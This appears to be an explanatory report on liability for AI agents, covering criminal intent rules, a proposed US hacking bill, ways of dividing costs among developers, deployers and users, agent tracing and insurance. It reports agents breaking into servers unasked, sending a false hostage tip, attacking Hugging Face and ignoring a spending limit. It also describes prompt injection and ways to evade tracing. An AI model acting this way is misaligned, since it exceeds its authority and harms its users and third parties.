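| Facts | Most likely state of mind | Invented tip under section 4906 | Break-in under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asked for the act | Intent | Crime by the user | Crime by the user |
| An attacker caused it through prompt injection | Intent, on the attacker's part | Crime by the attacker | Crime by the attacker |
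| The deployer learned that the agent had done it before and left it running | Recklessness | Probably no crime | Probably no crime |
| The developer saw it in tests and released the model without a remedy | Recklessness | Probably no crime | Probably no crime |
| Nobody foresaw it | Negligence at most | No crime | No crime |

A user who asks an agent to commit a break-in is responsible for the crime. The law likewise treats an adult who sends a small child to take a phone from a shop as the thief. The main difficulty is proving what the user asked for. An instruction to get a place in the class "whatever it takes" might show recklessness, but a jury would need more evidence to conclude that the user wanted a crime.

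The hardest case is a deployer that had been warned its agents might hack someone. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told CyberScoop that only the first company whose agents did this could plausibly claim not to have known they were capable of it. After several incidents, he argues, a company whose agents do it again has acted at least knowingly. His argument works well for recklessness but less well for knowledge, because a company that knows an agent might break in is not practically certain that it will.

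The distinction becomes less clear when a company runs an agent many times. In Anthropic's July review, about one cybersecurity test run in 23,500 was harmful. Suppose another company started one million runs with the same failure rate:

Expected harmful runs: 1,000,000 / 23,500 ≈ 43

The company could be practically certain that some runs would do harm, without expecting it from any particular run. A builder of many skyscrapers can likewise predict that some workers will die, but prosecutors don't normally charge the builder with knowingly killing them. Courts would probably treat the company's foresight as recklessness if the risk was unjustifiable.

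Deliberate ignorance can count as knowledge. Federal courts generally require proof that the defendant believed a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A deployer who switches off an agent's logs after a warning comes close to meeting that standard.

Developers are less directly involved in the crime because they usually don't choose the task or the target. Test results can prove that a developer knew about a risk, but they can also help its defence if it responded with sensible safeguards.

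For some other crimes, recklessness is enough. Pennsylvania punishes people who recklessly put someone in danger of death or serious injury. Suppose an agent phones in a false hostage report that sends armed police to a neighbour's house, and its owner finds out but leaves it connected to a phone line. If the agent does it again, prosecutors could charge the owner without proving that the owner knew about the second call.

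### When the defendant is a company

A company has no mind, so the law attributes its employees' mental states to it. Under federal law, a company is generally guilty of a crime that an employee commits as part of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) traces this rule to a 1909 Supreme Court decision about a railway company.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on agent hacks that the reports on that summer's incidents would read like an indictment containing a confession if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". The comparison conveys how serious the acts were, but an employee who broke into a server would know it, and the law would attribute that knowledge to the employer. The law recognises no such knowledge in software, so prosecutors lack that element.

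Some federal courts combine what different employees know to decide what their company knew. If one employee knows that a model breaks into servers and another knows that it has internet access, the company could be treated as knowing both. This helps prosecutors less under the CFAA, because courts are reluctant to infer a company's intent by combining what several innocent employees knew.

Pennsylvania's rule for most offences in its Crimes Code is narrower. A company is guilty only if its board or a senior manager authorised, requested, commanded, performed or recklessly tolerated the crime. A junior engineer's decision to send a false tip would therefore not normally make the company guilty.

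A court can fine a company but not imprison it, and its executives are not automatically guilty of its crimes, though there are exceptions. In 1975, the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, who had been fined $250 over rats in a Baltimore warehouse. He was guilty because his position gave him the power to correct the problem, and the food safety law did not require that he knew about it. The CFAA has no comparable rule.

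According to Dickinson Wright, one major AI provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term may determine who pays damages, but it is not a defence to a criminal charge.

Civil suits avoid some of these obstacles. Dickinson Wright describes two suits against OpenAI over its agents and products. In one, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology relies partly on California's computer access law, much of which also requires knowing conduct. In the other, Florida's attorney general is suing the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on a consumer protection theory that depends less on whether anyone knew about a particular hack. OpenAI is contesting the nonprofit's suit and points to the technical report it published, its slower development and a model it held back.

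### Two proposals for software without intentions

The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), worry that laws based on intent could make it legally safer to use an AI system than to act in person. They propose judging AI systems by objective standards of conduct instead. A court could presume that a system intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions, or ask whether it met a standard such as reasonable care. The people and companies that design, deploy and use the system would be responsible.

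A court would ask whether sending the Philadelphia tip met a reasonable standard of conduct, and then whether the company had taken reasonable steps to reduce the risk. It would not need to show from the model's calculations that the model meant to deceive anyone.

The main objection is that this suits compensation better than punishment. Ayres and Balkin's main examples are defamation and copyright, where the usual remedy is money. A prison sentence also condemns a person, which is hard to justify for someone who did not know anything was wrong. In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court overturned a conviction for online threats because the jury only had to decide how a reasonable person would understand the posts. Legislatures can make carelessness a crime, but courts are reluctant to assume they have.

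Mukherjee and Chang propose a framework, Operational Agency, that uses an AI system's behaviour as evidence about the people behind it without making the system a legal person. A court would treat the system's persistence in pursuing goals as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict outcomes as a proxy for foresight, and its safety design as a proxy for the standard of care. The court would then draw a graph of the people, companies and AI systems involved to trace how each contributed to the harm.

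In one example, a user asks a system for a report on market trends, and it launches other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user's request was lawful and general, so it proves little about the user's intent. Under the framework, a court might examine whether the developer rewarded the system for gathering as much text as possible and whether anyone limited what the other agents could copy.

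The approach could help prosecutors find overlooked decisions, but a system may appear to have a purpose that no person had. Alice's agent planned its break-in and noted that she was asleep, which suggests that she did not know, even though the planning looks like strong evidence of intent. Training can also produce behaviour that the developer never wanted. If a jury treats the agent's persistence as proof of a person's intent, that person may be convicted for the software's choices. The approach is safer when investigators use it to find emails, settings and test results that show what people knew.

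### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Chris Murphy (Democrat) announced a bill that would change some of these results in hacking cases. The table is based on MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

| Who | Conduct | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Operators of AI agents | Running an agent that causes hacking damage or loss | The operator runs the agent "knowingly", and the agent causes the harm "recklessly" |
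| Developers of AI agents | Failing to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place | The developer "knew, or had reason to know" that the agent could hack |

*AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that operators and developers could face criminal and civil liability under the bill. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to block operators and developers that commit, attempt or conspire to commit a hacking offence under the CFAA. Hawley says the bill would increase criminal penalties, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Murphy's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, promises prison time for developers that do not prioritise safety. None of these accounts gives a maximum sentence or fine.

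The standard for operators is hard to interpret because software can't consciously disregard a risk. A court might judge the agent's conduct objectively, much as Ayres and Balkin suggest. Alice could then be guilty just for knowingly running an assistant that behaved recklessly. But Hawley describes the rule as applying to users who deploy agents "in a reckless way", which would probably exclude Alice but cover a deployer who ignored a warning.

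The standard for developers is stricter than it looks, because anyone who releases a capable coding model has reason to know that it can hack. Most cases would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. In effect, developers could face criminal charges for negligence. Before the announcement, Hawley had described a narrower plan that covered companies that know their agents are capable of crimes.

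The bill concerns hacking, so it would not make the Philadelphia tip or a mistaken emergency call a crime.

Graham and MeriTalk say the senators introduced the bill, while Hawley's release, also carried by Targeted News Service, says only that they announced it. On 9 November, Dickinson Wright still described it as a proposal that might pass. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

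Hawley argues that liability would make companies think more carefully about how they train agents. He also says they should not be able to avoid responsibility for harm by calling their products uncontrollable. In *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026), Hawley compares AI developers to other manufacturers that must pay when a faulty product hurts someone. That comparison supports damages better than prison, because manufacturers often have to pay even without a guilty state of mind.

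Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of his party and the White House. President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI rules as a threat to US technological development. RedState's opinion piece *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) argues that heavy penalties would slow American companies in their competition with China. It also compares the bill to making a car manufacturer pay for a robbery because the robbers escaped in its car.

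The car comparison is fair when a criminal deliberately uses an agent, but much weaker when the agent breaks in unasked, because then there is no criminal user to charge. Bailey told CyberScoop that amending the CFAA to cover such hacks might not help, because laws of this kind are supposed to be neutral about technology.

Criminal liability could also discourage companies from reporting incidents. At the 30 September hearing, Chris Painter, president of METR, urged companies and the government to publish more about unwanted agent behaviour. But a company that does so gives prosecutors evidence that it knew about the risk. Under the wording "had reason to know", a developer could not protect itself by not testing, but it could still test thoroughly and keep the results private. A separate duty to report incidents would address that problem more directly.

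## How should responsibility be divided among developers, deployers and users?

Criminal law seldom covers harm that nobody intended, and the civil rules for such harm were mostly made for employees and physical products. Lawmakers could choose different rules for AI agents. Proposals differ on whether the cost should fall on whoever controlled the agent, profited from it, gave it permission or can best afford to pay.

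### The competing rules

The argument for making the deployer pay is that it chose the agent's task and gave the agent its access. Burgess's Downstream Principle, which treats accepting a tool as the receiver's own choice, supports the same result. Ayres and Balkin, quoted in Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025), add that nobody should owe others less care because they used an AI agent instead of a human one. If a clinic has to pay for a careless receptionist's mistakes, it should also pay for similar mistakes by its phone agent. But the clinic can't retrain the model, and it may learn about a fault only after the harm.

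A developer can change how a model behaves for every customer at once, and can spread the cost of harm by charging each of them slightly more. Shapira and colleagues cite legal scholars, including Sharkey and Gordon-Tapiero, who favour developer liability. This could take the form of product liability for a defective design, or a claim for unjust enrichment, which lets a court take away profits that a company made unfairly at other people's expense. Suppose a developer makes a $2 million profit from a feature that leaks private data, and the victims lose $300,000. Ordinary damages would leave the developer with $1.7 million, while an unjust enrichment claim could take the full $2 million. But a developer usually doesn't know what task its model will be given or how much money the agent can spend.

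Banks such as Citi want customers to pay for what an agent does if they gave it access. These customers gave permission and know best what they wanted. But *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) warns of a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human takes the blame despite having little control. A user who approved one misleading request among hundreds is in roughly this position.

Other proposals divide the cost. *Delegation Rights* (2026) would make account holders responsible for fraudulent instructions and for knowingly overriding required warnings. Agent providers would be responsible for actions outside the permitted scope, and websites for careless login security. The provider would then pay for the $900 flight, because its agent ignored a $400 limit. Mukherjee and Chang would judge users by what they knew or could have known about the system's abilities. They would also treat a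 developer as knowing about any risk that its system had flagged in its logs.

Colorado has written shared responsibility into law, but only for some discrimination claims. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) describes a 2026 statute under which developers and deployers each pay according to their relative fault when automated technology materially influences an important decision about someone. The paper also cites research by Hans that found no support for a simple version of the theory that jurors blame whichever company is richest, which is one worry about such rules.

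An insurer or a public fund could also pay the victims. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) cites work by Trout, Kierans and others arguing that AI agents may need public backstops, and proposals for pools in which companies insure each other. A fund could pay victims even if the responsible company is bankrupt or nobody can find it. But someone has to finance the fund, and how it collects the money affects how careful companies are.

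### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a test from Steven Shavell's 1987 analysis of accident law, under which liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. If several parties can each reduce it, exempting one of them gives that party too little reason to do so.

Suppose an agent causes an expected loss of $100 per user a year. The developer can halve the loss for $5 by training the model to stop when it meets an obstacle. The deployer can cut the remaining $50 by 80% for $10 by narrowing the agent's credentials. The user can halve the last $10 by checking every action, which takes about 40 seconds a day, or four hours a year, worth $60 at $15 an hour.

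Developer's precaution: loss falls from $100 to $50, saving $50 for $5

Deployer's precaution: loss falls from $50 to $10, saving $40 for $10

User's precaution: loss falls from $10 to $5, saving $5 for $60

Only the first two of the three precautions are worthwhile, so the lowest possible total cost is $25, made up of $15 for precautions and $10 of remaining loss. If the user also checked everything, the total would rise to $80.

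The table shows what each rule would lead to if the parties understood these figures, acted only to save money and could pay what they owed.

| Who pays for the harm | Precautions taken without contracts | Total cost without contracts | Total cost with contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | None | $100 | $25 |
| The developer | Developer's | $55 | $25 |
| The deployer | Deployer's | $30 | $25 |
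| All three equally | Deployer's | $30 | $25 |
| Developer 60%, deployer 40% | Developer's and deployer's | $25 | $25 |

Making the user pay has the worst result. Even if nobody else takes precautions, the user would have to spend $60 to avoid $50 of losses, so a sensible user would take none and bear the full $100. It can still make sense for users to pay when they could have prevented the harm for free, such as by not ordering an agent to commit fraud.

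Splitting losses equally among developers, deployers and users weakens the developer's incentive to prevent them. For example, if the deployer has already taken its own precaution, a $5 repair by the developer would reduce the loss from $20 to $10. A developer that pays a third of the loss would save only $3.33, so it wouldn't make the repair. With a 60% share it would save $6, enough to justify the repair, and the deployer's 40% share would still be large enough to justify its precaution.

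Contracts can correct a poor liability rule because the party that bears the loss can pay others to prevent it. A deployer liable for the whole loss could offer the developer $7 for the $5 repair and save $10 itself. A user liable for the whole loss could pay slightly more for a safer agent. The economist Ronald Coase made the general argument in 1960 that if bargaining is cheap and easy, the parties reach the efficient result whoever is liable at first, so the rule mainly determines who ends up poorer.

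Bargaining over agents is rarely that easy. Home users accept standard terms, can't check how a model was trained, and may be using free software with no supplier to bargain with. The plumber and other third parties aren't parties to these contracts. If the law left the loss with them, neither company would have a financial reason to spend the $15.

A negligence rule could also bring the cost down to $25. If courts required both cheap precautions, the developer and the deployer would take them to avoid liability, and the victims would bear the remaining $10. But courts would need to know roughly what each precaution costs and achieves, which is hard when the evidence is in a developer's private test results.

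If one party must pay alone, these figures suggest it should be the deployer. The developer could be the better choice if the figures were different, for example if a change to the model removed 90% of the harm. The deployer of a home assistant may also be its user, with no staff to set up narrow credentials. If the assistant is hosted, its provider can set them up once for all its customers, so the provider is a better choice to pay than the person at home.

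### What Kolt takes from agency law

Noam Kolt, who teaches law and computer science at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, compares AI agents to people who act for others. He draws ideas from agency law but doesn't argue that courts should apply it directly. In his main example, a user gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months.

The agent in this example may have information that the user lacks. The user can't easily tell before hiring a general assistant whether it can run a shop, or tell from a profit at the end whether it treated customers honestly. Human agents have a duty to tell their principals important facts. Developers could design AI agents to do the same, but researchers can't yet reliably establish what a model "knows" or whether it reports that accurately.

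The agent also has a lot of discretion, because the instruction doesn't mention which products to sell or how to advertise them. Under agency law, a human agent is expected to interpret such an instruction reasonably and sometimes to ask for clarification. A human agent may normally pass work to somebody else only if the principal has indicated consent, or in an emergency when the principal can't be reached. An AI agent that creates other agents could follow a similar rule.

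Human agents also owe their principals loyalty. Kolt sees only limited evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own, but profit-making companies build them. An agent might, for example, use its user's confidential information for marketing or to train a new model. With a duty of loyalty, users would not have to forbid every such conflict in advance. Kolt thinks loyalty to the user is not enough, because an agent could serve its user perfectly while harming other people.

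Like Gabison and Xian, Kolt doubts that bonuses and penalties work on software, and he notes that many failures come from a lack of ability rather than loyalty. He would therefore divide liability among the people and companies behind the agent according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. Relevant evidence includes who saw the safety tests and who could change the design.

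These two criteria can conflict. In the example above, the deployer can prevent more of the harm, but a large developer is more likely to be able to compensate the victims. Joint and several liability would let the victims collect from the developer anyway.

Kolt warns against basing liability on how much control an operator actually exercised. He quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who points out that operators could then escape liability by not controlling their programs. For example, an owner who switched off every approval request would be safer in court than one who read them all. Agency law avoids this problem by requiring people to take care in selecting and supervising their agents. But Kolt doubts whether liability should be limited to foreseeable harm when AI agents are so unpredictable.

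He also worries about specialised agents. Agency law expects more of an agent with special skills, so an AI agent built for tax advice might have to meet a higher standard than a general assistant that answers the same question. Large developers could therefore refuse to build specialised agents, leaving the work to smaller companies with fewer resources and less reliable products. Courts could reduce this problem by basing the standard on the task. A company would then gain nothing by calling its tax adviser a general assistant, though it might still block tax questions altogether.

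### Finding out whose agent it was

Liability rules can't help a victim who doesn't know whose agent caused the harm. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face could see the attack but had no standard way to trace it to OpenAI. *Who Owns This Agent* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack was linked to OpenAI only when the two companies' separate investigations connected.

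Under one proposal, an authorised body, such as a police unit or a platform's abuse team, could trace an agent that uses a model on a company's servers. The body puts a distinctive reference code into something the agent is about to read, then asks model companies to search their logs for the code within a narrow period. A match identifies the customer account behind the agent.

When the agent's owner was not trying to hide, the researchers recovered every code they planted in test conversations and in the server responses of hacking exercises. But on web pages, an agent's software sometimes removed the code before the model could read it. For owners who rewrite incoming text, the researchers used combinations of features such as topic, tone and page layout, which can survive rewording.

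Matching these features is less precise. With one setting and no attempt at evasion, the method found 96.4% of marked conversations but also wrongly matched 1.5% of unmarked ones. For web pages, the figures were 96.9% and 10.6%. Suppose 10,000 other conversations take place during the search period:

False matches at 1.5%: 10,000 × 0.015 = 150

False matches at a stricter setting: 10,000 × 0.002 = 20

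The stricter setting finds only 79% of the marked conversations, and any given name on the list is still far more likely to be an innocent customer than the right one. Investigators can use the list for leads, but it isn't strong enough proof to justify closing an account. Deliberate evasion can lower the recovery rate considerably, though in several tests it also made the agent worse at its task.

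Chocron and colleagues tested the method on synthetic conversations, archived web pages and specially built hacking exercises, not on a model company's real logs. The method can't trace someone who runs a model on their own computer. The account it identifies may belong to an agent provider with thousands of customers, in which case only the provider's records could show whose agent it was. The method would have helped with the false tip in Philadelphia only if the police had put a code on the page before the model visited.

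A simpler idea is to give each agent an identifier that it shows to the people and websites it deals with. Kolt describes a proposal by Alan Chan and colleagues that combines identifiers with activity logs and real-time monitoring. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor, also wants labels on agents, and compares agents that nobody can identify or switch off to abandoned satellites, which may collide with working ones. Labels would help most with careless owners, since a fraudster could leave the label off or copy someone else's.

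The main objection to agent identifiers is privacy. If an agent showed the same identifier everywhere, companies could learn that its owner had contacted both a debt adviser and a divorce lawyer. A system like car number plates would be less intrusive. Outsiders would see only a code, and a registry would reveal the owner's name in response to a lawful request. The code would also need to change between websites, or companies could still link the visits.

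Chocron and colleagues propose an alternative to universal registration in which only authorised bodies could ask a model company to search its customers' conversations. The company would keep a record of each request, and unrelated conversations would stay inside the company. But it would have to store conversations for long enough to search them, and a false match could expose someone who did nothing wrong. That intrusion would be hard to justify for a nuisance call but easier to defend after a break-in that exposed thousands of people's documents.

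### What insurers cover

Many business insurance policies do not mention AI, so insurers and customers are left to argue after a loss about whether the policy covers it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) calls this "silent coverage" and describes how insurers have responded. Since January 2026, standard forms from the Insurance Services Office have let US insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions, and regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms.

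A business may therefore have to buy separate cover. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists several products on sale by May 2026.

| Insurer or agency | Product | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla | AI liability | Limit raised to $25 million in January 2026 |
| AIUC | AI agent liability | Up to $50 million, tied to an audit |
| Testudo | AI liability for mid-sized companies | Began underwriting in January 2026 |
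| HSB, part of Munich Re | AI liability for small businesses | Launched in March 2026 |
| Apollo ibott | Liability for autonomous systems and agents | Operates through a Lloyd's syndicate |

These products cover businesses, so they are little help to someone whose home assistant phones thousands of strangers.

Insurance can encourage precautions if the insurer can check them. In the earlier example, a deployer that owes all the damages would pay a premium of about $100 per user if nobody took precautions and about $10 if both precautions were in place, before the insurer's own costs. The lower premium would give the deployer a reason to narrow the agent's credentials and choose a safer model. A fund that charges every company the same fee doesn't reward companies for taking precautions.

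Insurers still have little experience on which to base prices for covering AI agents. A fault in a popular model could also affect thousands of customers in the same week, whereas house fires are mostly independent of each other. Compulsory insurance would make victims more likely to be compensated, but it would effectively ban any agent that no insurer will cover at an affordable price.

### Could the agent itself pay?

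Some writers want the law to hold AI agents responsible directly. *How to Count AIs* (2026) distinguishes "thin" identity, which links an agent to an accountable human, from "thick" identity, which would pick out a lasting agent with stable goals. It argues that thin identity will solve only a small share of the problems. Employees can be liable as well as their employers because no employer controls everything its staff do, and the same reasoning would apply to AI agents. The argument assumes that agents have goals of their own and that penalties can influence them, which is doubtful for a model whose memory is a file its owner can delete.

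Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, suggests that agents could put up cryptocurrency in advance as collateral for harm they cause, with more required from agents with poor records. Xu recommends starting with liability for the agent's creator or operator and moving gradually towards insurance and collateral. The paper cites no statutes or court cases, and its conclusion begins with the words "Gemini said", so it is weak evidence that the plan would work.

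*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) goes further and describes agents as legally identifiable businesses that lose their deposits when they break the rules. Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, and the proposed system uses NetX's token, so Ruan has an interest in its adoption.

Collateral could give victims quick access to some money, but the people behind the agent might use it to limit their own liability. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $500,000 of harm, and its owner could remove the risk for $1,000. The owner has given the agent $10,000 to hold as collateral.

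Owner's expected loss with full liability: 0.01 × $500,000 = $5,000

Owner's expected loss if only the deposit is at risk: 0.01 × $10,000 = $100

An owner with full liability would pay for the precaution, but one who could lose only the deposit would not, and if the harm occurred, $490,000 of the victims' losses would go uncompensated. Legal personhood would have the same effect if the agent replaced its owner as the defendant. Giving the agent a reason to protect its own money might make matters worse, because its interests could then conflict with those of the person it works for, as Oliver points out in a passage that Kolt quotes.

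A deposit is much more useful when the owner or provider stays liable for any losses it doesn't cover. *Delegation Rights* suggests that providers of high-risk agents may have to carry insurance or post a bond before their agents are certified. If an agent with a $10,000 bond caused $500,000 in losses, victims could claim the $10,000 at once and sue the provider for the other $490,000.
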